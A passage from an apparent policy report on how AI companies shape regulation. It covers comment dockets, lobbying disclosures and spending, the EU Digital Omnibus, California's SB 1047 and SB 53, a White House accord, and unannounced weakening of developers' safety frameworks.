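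Fan and Yao examined individual duties in 36 EPA rulemakings with 70,075 usable comments. They extracted the duties from each proposed and final rule and matched comments to the duties they discussed. Duties that five or more commenters discussed changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But the difference was too uncertain to confirm among duties in the same rulemaking, so it may only show that agencies revise contentious rules more. Duties that attracted opposition changed about as often as those that attracted support.

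The most useful finding is that most revisions affected duties that no commenter had addressed. The EPA, at least, evidently makes many changes for its own reasons. When an agency changes a clause after a company objects to it, the agency might have made the change anyway. Similarly, a clause in the EU code that moved in the direction a company wanted is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears.

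Fan and Yao also found that organisations' comments were concentrated on duties whose wording agencies tidied up, while individuals made up a larger share of the commenters on duties whose substance changed. This is not good evidence that individuals are more persuasive, because Fan and Yao had to identify organisations from comment titles and were comparing different rulemakings. They suggest that the main inequality arises earlier, in who has the resources to find and contest a particular duty in a 200-page proposal. Frontier developers can easily find and contest such duties.

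Public comments may convey expertise with less pressure attached than private meetings do. Fan and Yao describe a study by Libgober and Rashin, who read comments on major financial rules and found that most were purely informational, with few threats to involve the courts or Congress. However, companies may prefer to make threats in private, so public comments could understate how much they use threats to influence rules.

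### What developers got from the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan allows a more direct comparison between what developers asked for and what the government did. The White House accepted comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and published the plan on 23 July. The plan is advisory, and only part of it concerns safety.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. They finished before the plan came out, so they could not tell which requests would succeed. The companies disagreed with one another, as Meyer (2025) also found when he compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google just after the deadline. In *AI in every home*, Dinesh and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, later compared comments with the finished plan.

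| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on AI | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Told agencies to consider limiting funds for states with restrictive rules, but could not override their laws |
| Make developers test for national security risks if evidence shows such risks | Anthropic | Supported testing by the government, with no such duty for developers |
| Support open models, which anyone can download | Meta, IBM | Endorsed them |
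| Create a nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Proposed exploring one |
| Loosen or narrow export controls | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Called for stricter enforcement |
| Tighten export controls | Anthropic | Called for stricter enforcement |

The data-centre permit is the clearest match. A builder whose project affects federally protected water normally needs an individual permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, while a nationwide permit covers a whole class of projects at once. PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations* reports that Meta and an industry coalition specifically asked for nationwide permits to include data centres. According to a letter by Senator Schiff (2025), an executive order issued on the same day as the plan told the Army to review whether a nationwide permit for data centres was needed. The request was so specific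 that coincidence is unlikely. But writing it took knowledge of water law, which an environmental lawyer could have supplied without any expertise in AI.

Dinesh attributes the plan's support for open models largely to Meta, saying that no other top AI company discussed the subject. Meta may have persuaded the White House, but Dinesh's list of companies is short. Carvão and colleagues found that IBM made a particularly strong case for open models and that Intel also favoured open-source software.

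Dinesh also treats export controls as a sign that industry influence has limits, because Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser or narrower rules. But Anthropic had asked for strict controls and for treaties committing countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to align with US rules. The outcome could just as easily show one developer prevailing over three others, though the government more likely chose the advice that suited its own views on national security.

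The paper's legal argument has a similar problem. The paper infers that industry arguments must have influenced the plan because agencies must consider all relevant comments. But that duty applies to proposed rules, and the plan began with a request for information. Even with a proposed rule, an agency can consider a comment without changing anything in response.

Timing is also a reason for caution, because Trump's executive order of January 2025 promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone could comment. The comments therefore cannot have caused the plan's general preference for light regulation, though they could have suggested ways to carry it out. Companies may have helped to shape the January order, but the docket contains no evidence either way.

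Anthropic's request for testing is the most relevant to safety codes. Anthropic has detailed knowledge of frontier models and suggested a duty that would apply to itself, but the government did not adopt it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the same submission asked officials to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly. That request fitted the government's aims much better. Agreement with the White House seems to be a better predictor of which requests succeeded than technical expertise.

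The tech industry welcomed the plan, which Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called its "dream". Shortly before its release, a coalition of more than 90 civil society groups said in a statement published by the AI Now Institute that the plan was "written by Big Tech interests". The coalition therefore can't have based that charge on a comparison of the final text with the comments.

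IAPP compared the plan with the comments of 755 organisations. Many had asked for privacy legislation, guidance on copyright and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, but the plan contained none of these. It also prioritised matters that few organisations had raised, such as "woke AI". Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright. Some sent a form letter, which Tran and colleagues reproduce, that opposed the special exceptions it said OpenAI and Google wanted. The plan did not mention copyright, so neither side got what it had asked for.

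### Consultations without a docket

*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with each government's outreach and the design of the consultation. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms about 24%.

A Californian working group received a more even mix of comments on the draft report on frontier AI it published in March 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each providing at least a quarter. The final report explains how the group used the feedback, which the AI Office did only in part for the EU code. But it does not identify who made each suggestion, so outsiders can see that a change came from feedback without knowing whether a developer asked for it.

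US officials have since worked out some of the most important terms for frontier models without this kind of consultation. In July 2026 the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models, as Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. Voluntary standards do not have to go through notice and comment, so a university that disagreed with a developer's technical claim in those talks would have had no docket in which to read the claim or reply to it.

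## What do lobbying disclosures show and miss?

The 2026 talks between US officials and AI companies left no docket, but the companies still had to file lobbying reports for those months, disclosing how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which lobbyists they used. Companies rarely have to disclose what they said, so lobbying records are much better evidence of access than of expertise.

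### What companies have to disclose

| Record | Money | Subjects | People | Content of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | Yearly estimate, usually a range | EU laws and policies the company follows | Staff numbers, and names of those with Parliament passes | No |
| European Commission meeting logs | None | Topic of each meeting | Officials and organisations | Short minutes since 2025 |
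| US Lobbying Disclosure Act reports | Quarterly total | Issue areas, bills and offices contacted | Lobbyists' names | No |
| California lobbying reports | Quarterly total | Bills and agency actions | Lobbyists and hired firms | No |

The Commission's meeting logs come closest to recording the content of lobbying. They cover commissioners, their advisers and, since January 2025, all Commission managers. The independent experts who wrote the EU code were not Commission managers, so the logs do not cover their private meetings with companies. In California, legislative staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in their published analyses, so a company's position is often public even though its lobbying report doesn't include it.

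The US act requires a company to name an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. An engineer who flies to Washington twice to explain a test result will usually not appear. The act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and the EU register has a similar exemption for data and expertise requested by the institutions. These exemptions are sensible, because officials should be able to ask a question without turning the answer into lobbying. But as a result, disclosures can omit the advice in which a developer's knowledge matters most.

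### How much the companies spend

April to June 2026 is the most recent quarter with separate figures for all six companies below. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the US political reform group Issue One, covers all six, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) covers five.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 (Issue One) | Same quarter (Axios) |
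|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $5.3 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Nearly $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Not given |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The two counts differ by $1.7 million for Google, perhaps because Issue One included more filings from Google's parent company. The companies also define lobbying differently. Anthropic uses the lobbying act's definitions, while Nvidia has used a tax-code definition that also counts some state and grassroots lobbying.

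Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is growing much faster than Meta's. The three companies together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, up 61% from a year earlier (POGO, a US watchdog, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

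The amount of spending POGO reports is less certain than the trend. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to only $4.4 million. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives a third-quarter total of nearly $6 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which would count the same money twice because a company's own total should already include them.

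Totals for "AI lobbying" as a whole are even less precise, because companies do not have to report their spending separately for each subject. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It included anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, so a hospital's lobbyist could be counted for a single mention of AI.

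Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) uses a Financial Times analysis to break down annual spending by company: close to €10 million each for Amazon and Meta, €8 million for Apple, €7 million for Microsoft and €4.5 million for Google.

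Spending is evidently a poor guide to how often officials meet with a company. Google spent the least of the five, yet it had more meetings with the Commission and Parliament than any single European company. Kitson gives no spending figures for OpenAI, Nvidia or Anthropic, but lists all three among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026.

#### Civil society's side

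The EU register does not allow a direct comparison between companies' lobbying spending and civil society's, because non-commercial groups declare their whole budget rather than what they spend on lobbying. The US counts by Issue One and POGO cover only companies and their trade associations. American tax law still gives some idea of the gap, since a charity that chooses the tax code's fixed limit may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, about half of what Anthropic spent in three months. Charities can exceed this limit by setting up sister organisations to lobby, but they still have to raise the money.

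Staff numbers are also lopsided. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. In Brussels, SOMO found that big technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day in the first half of 2025, most often about AI. Few charities could send someone to that many meetings, even if invited.

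#### Election money

Companies and their executives also pay for election campaigns, which lobbying reports do not cover. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million, from donors including OpenAI, Anthropic and several executives and investors. Johnson and Kimelman's *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on California races that could affect AI rules.

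By comparison, POGO counts about $37 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024. Most of the combined total would be election money, which can help a friendly candidate win but doesn't pay for explaining to officials how a model works.

### Following one company and one bill

Anthropic (2026) listed the AI OVERWATCH Act in its lobbying report for January to March 2026, under "matters related to export controls and model distillation". The act is a House bill on exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The company reported total lobbying expenses of $1.56 million for the quarter and named seven lobbyists.

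Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists the bill again with nearly the same description, along with 13 other bills, the federal budget and an export rule. Nine of the bills are described only as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". One of these, the AI National Security Safeguards Act, sounds closer to a safety code than most of the others, but the report gives no bill number for it.

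The form has no field for a company's position, the wording it proposed or the evidence it supplied. It shows that seven people lobbied on computer-industry issues and that the company contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, but not which of the seven discussed the AI OVERWATCH Act, with whom, or how much of the money was spent on it.

Readers have to infer Anthropic's position from other records. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls in its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, so it probably supported a bill to tighten them, although it wrote those comments before the bill existed.

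The second-quarter report is harder to interpret. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself in June, and that the company's models went offline while it rushed to negotiate. Unlike the previous quarter's report, this one lists Commerce and the Treasury among the offices contacted. If an Anthropic lobbyist raised "export controls" with Commerce, the filing would not show whether the lobbyist wanted tighter controls on chips, looser ones on Anthropic's models, or both.

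### Who is missing from the filings

#### Engineers and executives

Company leaders can have a lot of influence without counting as lobbyists. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about a national AI regulator, but Meta's filing would not have named him for that call unless he also spent a fifth of his time lobbying. According to Issue One, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Advice that members give through a formal federal advisory committee does not count as lobbying under the act.

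#### Former officials

Companies must state a lobbyist's recent government jobs, but only when they first list the person. Anthropic's report for January to March 2026 lists three new lobbyists. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, one was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026, and one worked for a House committee until 2012. The field for past government jobs is blank for the four lobbyists Anthropic had listed before. Legis1, a site that summarises such filings, reports that one of those four had been chief of staff to a Republican congresswoman.

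Nvidia hired a law firm that gave it ten more lobbyists, including former senior staff to the leaders of both parties in Congress, according to another Legis1 summary. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that OpenAI recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. US lobbying forms don't cover earlier jobs at other companies.

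Most of these lobbyists know how Congress works and who makes the decisions, but none of the government jobs listed in Anthropic's report is obviously technical. The technical substance of the company's advice probably comes from colleagues the report doesn't list. It also wouldn't list a researcher who moved from a government testing team to a developer, unless the researcher became a lobbyist.

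#### Associations, think tanks and consultants

Companies also work through organisations they fund. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, estimated that the EU AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The centre belongs to a US think tank, ITIF, whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. SOMO argues that companies pay for such research because they expect it to support them. ITIF replied that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money and has also criticised technology companies.

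Both could be right, because a company can choose to fund people who already agree with it. Officials have a reason to check an estimate when they learn of the funding, but they can't tell from the funding alone whether the estimate is wrong.

Consultancies raise a similar problem. Oxera wrote two reports for Amazon, both concluding that a proposed EU competition law would probably reduce innovation. Oxera told SOMO that its work was "evidence-based analysis that informs policy debates", not lobbying. Officials who read such a report alongside a trade association's letter may think the two sources are independent when the same company helped pay for both.

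Hired lobbying firms are easier to trace in the United States because they file their own reports. They earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. But their reports include no more about the advice than their clients' reports do.

Much of what outsiders know about the content of lobbying comes from records other than disclosures. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory's report on the AI Act negotiations, draws on internal documents that campaigners obtained, and leaks revealed the companies' papers on the EU code.

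### What a lobbying budget pays for

A lobbying total combines pay for people who can explain a safety evaluation with pay for people who have access to senators, so readers can't tell from it which kind a company hired. The total also covers every subject the company lobbies on. Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, but its lobbyists also worked on online child safety, privacy and energy, so the gap in spending doesn't measure a gap in knowledge about frontier models.

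Lobbying spending seems to follow a company's political trouble more closely than its expertise. Anthropic's spending rose about 25% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when the Commerce Department imposed controls on the company. OpenAI's spending reached a quarterly record while the government was delaying its latest model. Neither company can have become much more expert in three months, though officials may have had more questions for them. The most useful advice may also cost very little, perhaps only a plane ticket for an engineer who could show in an hour that a proposed test doesn't work.

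The total a company spends on lobbying also doesn't show what the company wants. Some AI companies favour more oversight, as POGO points out, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The EU code's revised reporting rule and the survey of former EPA officials suggest that officials learn from lobbying, but nobody could have found this evidence by looking at spending.

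### Comparing the Digital Omnibus with lobby papers

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU privacy law, the AI Act and other digital rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl tried to trace influence on its text in *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights*, published on 14 January 2026, which sets passages from the proposal beside quotations from companies and trade associations.

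Several companies have put their requests in writing, in a public consultation or in papers to governments. Germany's lobby register is especially useful because it publishes position papers as well as names and spending. It includes an August 2025 paper in which Google asked for changes to EU privacy law.

The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) analyses eight changes and finds that seven closely match industry positions. The two groups themselves attribute the eighth, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers. The matches vary in strength. Dot Europe, DigitalEurope and CCIA, which appear in the comparison below, are trade associations whose members include large American technology companies.

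| Proposed change | What industry had requested | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No public registration for AI systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Dot Europe asked for this, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether | Very close to Dot Europe's request |
| Delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for at least 12 months after standards or guidance, and Meta for a pause of the whole act | Same direction, but less than Meta wanted |
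| Websites may measure their own audience without consent | Google asked for an exemption for "first-party audience measurement" | Very close |
| Companies may refuse requests for personal data that abuse the right of access | Google wanted to refuse requests that took disproportionate effort | Same article, different grounds |

As with the AI Action Plan, a close match doesn't show that the companies caused the change. The German government, for example, also lobbied for limits on access requests. The two groups started from what the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that had asked for it. A fairer test would start from everything the companies asked for and count how much of it the Commission rejected. The groups' quotations include requests that the Commission did not fully grant, such as Meta's call for a pause.

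DigitalEurope (2026) replied on 23 February that large technology companies were a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies in fields such as manufacturing, health care and energy. Each member has one vote, and all corporate members pay the same fee. DigitalEurope also said its proposals would clarify privacy law without removing core safeguards. It objected that the campaigners had attributed positions to it selectively, but it did not dispute the quotations.

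The voting rules are a reasonable answer to the charge that Big Tech controls DigitalEurope. But members with more staff to draft the association's papers could still influence it, a concern that Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised about trade associations in general. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond and that CCIA declined to comment.

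None of the eight changes concerns the AI Act's safety duties for the most capable models, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about frontier safety codes. Most of the requests are also legal or commercial rather than technical.

One exception concerns sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. Google argued that developers needed such data to detect and correct bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The campaigners replied that research suggests such corrections often fail. Officials could run experiments to test these claims if they had the staff and access to the systems.

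## What happens when developers write the first version?

Companies that lobbied on the EU code and the Digital Omnibus were trying to change texts that someone else had written. A company that writes the first version is in a stronger position, because everyone else has to notice what is missing and argue for adding it.

American cases differ in who supplied the starting text. Legislators wrote California's SB 1047. For SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, legislators borrowed heavily from the safety frameworks developers had already published. The White House accord reportedly began as a draft by Mark Zuckerberg.

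| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A state senator's bill | Developers' frameworks, adapted in a senator's bill | A developer's draft, according to press reports |
| Who judges whether safeguards are good enough | The developer, then a court | The developer | The developer and its auditor |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Required, with no date for finishing |
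| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | None |
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Signed, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer it covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would also have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the law, and the attorney general could have sued a developer before any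 harm occurred.

Even this bill drew partly on developers' own policies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and both resemble the protocol in the bill. The legislators' main addition was to let officials and courts judge whether a protocol was good enough.

Anthropic objected to that addition. On 23 July 2024 it wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly committee that would consider the bill next, that it did not support the bill as written but could if it were substantially changed. The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August.

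| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before harm only in narrow cases, such as failing to publish a protocol | Main penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it took reasonable care | "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
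| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with a nine-member board taking over some of its work |
| Drop the duty on cloud providers to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | Duty kept |

Anthropic argued that safety science was too young for the state to prescribe methods, and that developers should choose their own and face liability if a catastrophe followed. Judging how young the science is takes technical knowledge, but people who have never trained a model can judge whether liability would deter developers, because that is a legal and economic question. Liability is a weaker deterrent, for example, when the damage is more than the company could pay.

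Most of the changes concerned enforcement and penalties, which, by the signs set out earlier, suggests that they came more from bargaining than from knowledge. Anthropic could not opt out of a statute the way it could have declined to sign the EU code. But it could offer its support, which was valuable to Wiener because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Wiener credited Anthropic's proposals when he announced the amendments. That is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a letter and a law, although other critics had made some of the same complaints.

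On 21 August 2024 Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Thresholds were probably not his main reason for the veto, though he may have changed his mind about them.

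### How company frameworks became state law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with outside experts on a replacement. The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In January 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. The working group's final report, in June, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. In July, Wiener added the duties on safety frameworks to SB 53.

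In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) traces the law's design to the working group. California trusts developers, "which hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The expertise asymmetry is therefore an explicit reason for the law's design. Ziosi also notes that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

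| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Which model capabilities would signal that danger |
| Testing | The developer must describe how it assesses the risk | The tests, how hard to push the model and what counts as a pass |
| Outside assessors | The developer must describe how it uses them | How much work to give them, if any |
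| Compliance | The developer must follow its own framework and must not make misleading statements about the risk | How precise its promises are |
| Revision | A new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Whether the new version is stricter or weaker |
| Incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An initial judgement of whether an incident qualifies |

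The law adds a good deal to a voluntary framework. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether or ignore it without risking a fine. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers, and the state learns of incidents that a company might have kept private.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also gives them a legal reason to write vaguer ones. A company that promises to run a particular weapons test before every release commits a violation if it ever skips the test, but catching a violation is much harder if the company only promises to test "as appropriate." Developers' only reasons to be more specific are public criticism and their own conscience.

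So far California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Ziosi acknowledges that the state still needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act started out different from SB 53 but ended up similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state as well as the company would have had a say in whether the risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for most incident reports and created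 an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

Company-defined frameworks have thus spread from a few developers' websites to three states. This does not prove that developers controlled the result, because a legislator who wants to pass a bill quickly, and has seen a governor veto a stricter one, has good reason to copy a form that companies already use. Still, Anthropic's July 2024 request that companies decide the content of their own protocols has been much more successful than the bill it addressed.

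The people with enough expertise to design such laws also move between government and industry. Cuéllar, who contributed to Ziosi's report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

### Zuckerberg and the White House accord

Zuckerberg told reporters on the day of the signing that the industry's leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Accounts published the next day described a larger role for him. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, traced the idea to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted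 the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises that account and another in Politico. At the dinner, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Both outlets relied on anonymous sources. Semafor had one source and two others who confirmed the story, and Politico had five, some of whom may also have spoken to Semafor. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The accounts agree on the main point, and Zuckerberg's own remark is consistent with them, so he probably wrote the first draft. Without a published copy, outsiders can't tell how much the officials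 changed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four commitments most clearly. The accord had no timetable, but in early December the companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

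| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
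| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no penalties, and the December dates are voluntary too. The dates set a deadline for having rules, but each company will publish its own roadmap and set its own minimum standards. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". It is not clear what the task force could do to a company that failed to do so.

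Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Microsoft develops its own models and has published a safety framework, so a law on frontier developers would probably cover it even though the accord does not.

The accord also covers models before release, when the EU code does not yet require a full report. Under the accord, companies should have controls during training and make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. A voluntary text can be broad because a company risks little by promising more than it delivers.

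#### Did the accord depend on what developers know?

Very little in the four commitments requires knowledge of AI. Banks and other large companies have long had internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that reads the results. A financial regulator could have written much of the accord. The clause on hacking reflects recent incidents, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed them publicly. A developer's knowledge would have been useful for defining a dangerous capability and working out how to test for one, but the accord does neither.

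Zuckerberg's advantage came from making the proposal. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this advantage in 1978. Suppose, for example, the strictness of a rule runs from 0, meaning no rule, to 1. Officials want 0.6 and a company wants 0.2. The company proposes a rule, which the officials can only accept or reject. If rejecting it would leave no rule, they accept 0.2, because it is closer to 0.6 than 0 is. The company gets what it wants, even though both sides know everything about the subject.

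Now suppose that a bill with a strictness of 0.5 will pass if the officials refuse the company's draft. They will turn down anything weaker, so the company has to offer at least 0.5. The company's power therefore depends on what happens if the officials reject its draft.

In Washington, the alternatives were weak. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 4 September that industry would run either of the regulators under consideration. Zuckerberg had called Trump about one such proposal and within weeks had supplied a milder text. In California, developers negotiating over SB 53 faced a legislature that had already passed SB 1047, which may help explain why SB 53 has fines and the accord does not.

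Trump was probably less reluctant than he appears in the example, since he dislikes limits on AI. If he and Zuckerberg wanted similarly strict rules, the accord reflects their agreement more than either side's power over the other. The text also began with a conversation at dinner, regardless of how much Meta spends on lobbying.

### When the company can also rewrite the text

Under SB 53 and the EU code, developers write their safety frameworks and can later revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured what developers changed and how clearly they told readers about it.

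Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the companies' accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven of the developers had at least two versions. The study tracked commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 rows of data. Each row records whether a commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new.

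A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Changing "we will test" to "we may test", for example, was a material weakening. The change was then classified by what someone who read only the company's own account would learn. It was announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account pointed to the commitment, or to that kind of commitment, without giving the substance or direction of the change. Otherwise it was silent.

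| Material changes in the eight pairs with a company account | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 of 392 | 36% |
| Partially announced | 134 of 392 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Weakenings not fully announced | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings not fully announced | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The main finding is that developers did not fully announce 64% of material changes. This figure excludes four revisions by xAI, which published no account of them. If all 88 material changes in those revisions counted as unannounced, the figure would rise to about 71%.

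Some of the examples involve the most important clauses in a safety code. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve changelog items mentioned the change. Anthropic's largest revision made 86 material changes. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments that bound it alone, but its account did not clearly identify 58 of the changes.

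Zhu also finds that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, such changes make up about 48% of all material changes. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. Whether the new commitments make up for the weakened ones depends on what they cover, which these counts don't measure. Some weakenings may also have been sensible, such as dropping a test that did not work. The study did not judge whether any change made a model more dangerous.

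The legal duty to justify changes does not seem to have helped much yet. Developers left 60% of material changes unannounced or only partly announced in revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% afterwards. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%, which does not support the worry that legal liability would lead developers to weaken commitments faster. Both comparisons rest on three revisions before the law and five after it, so they could easily change as developers publish more.

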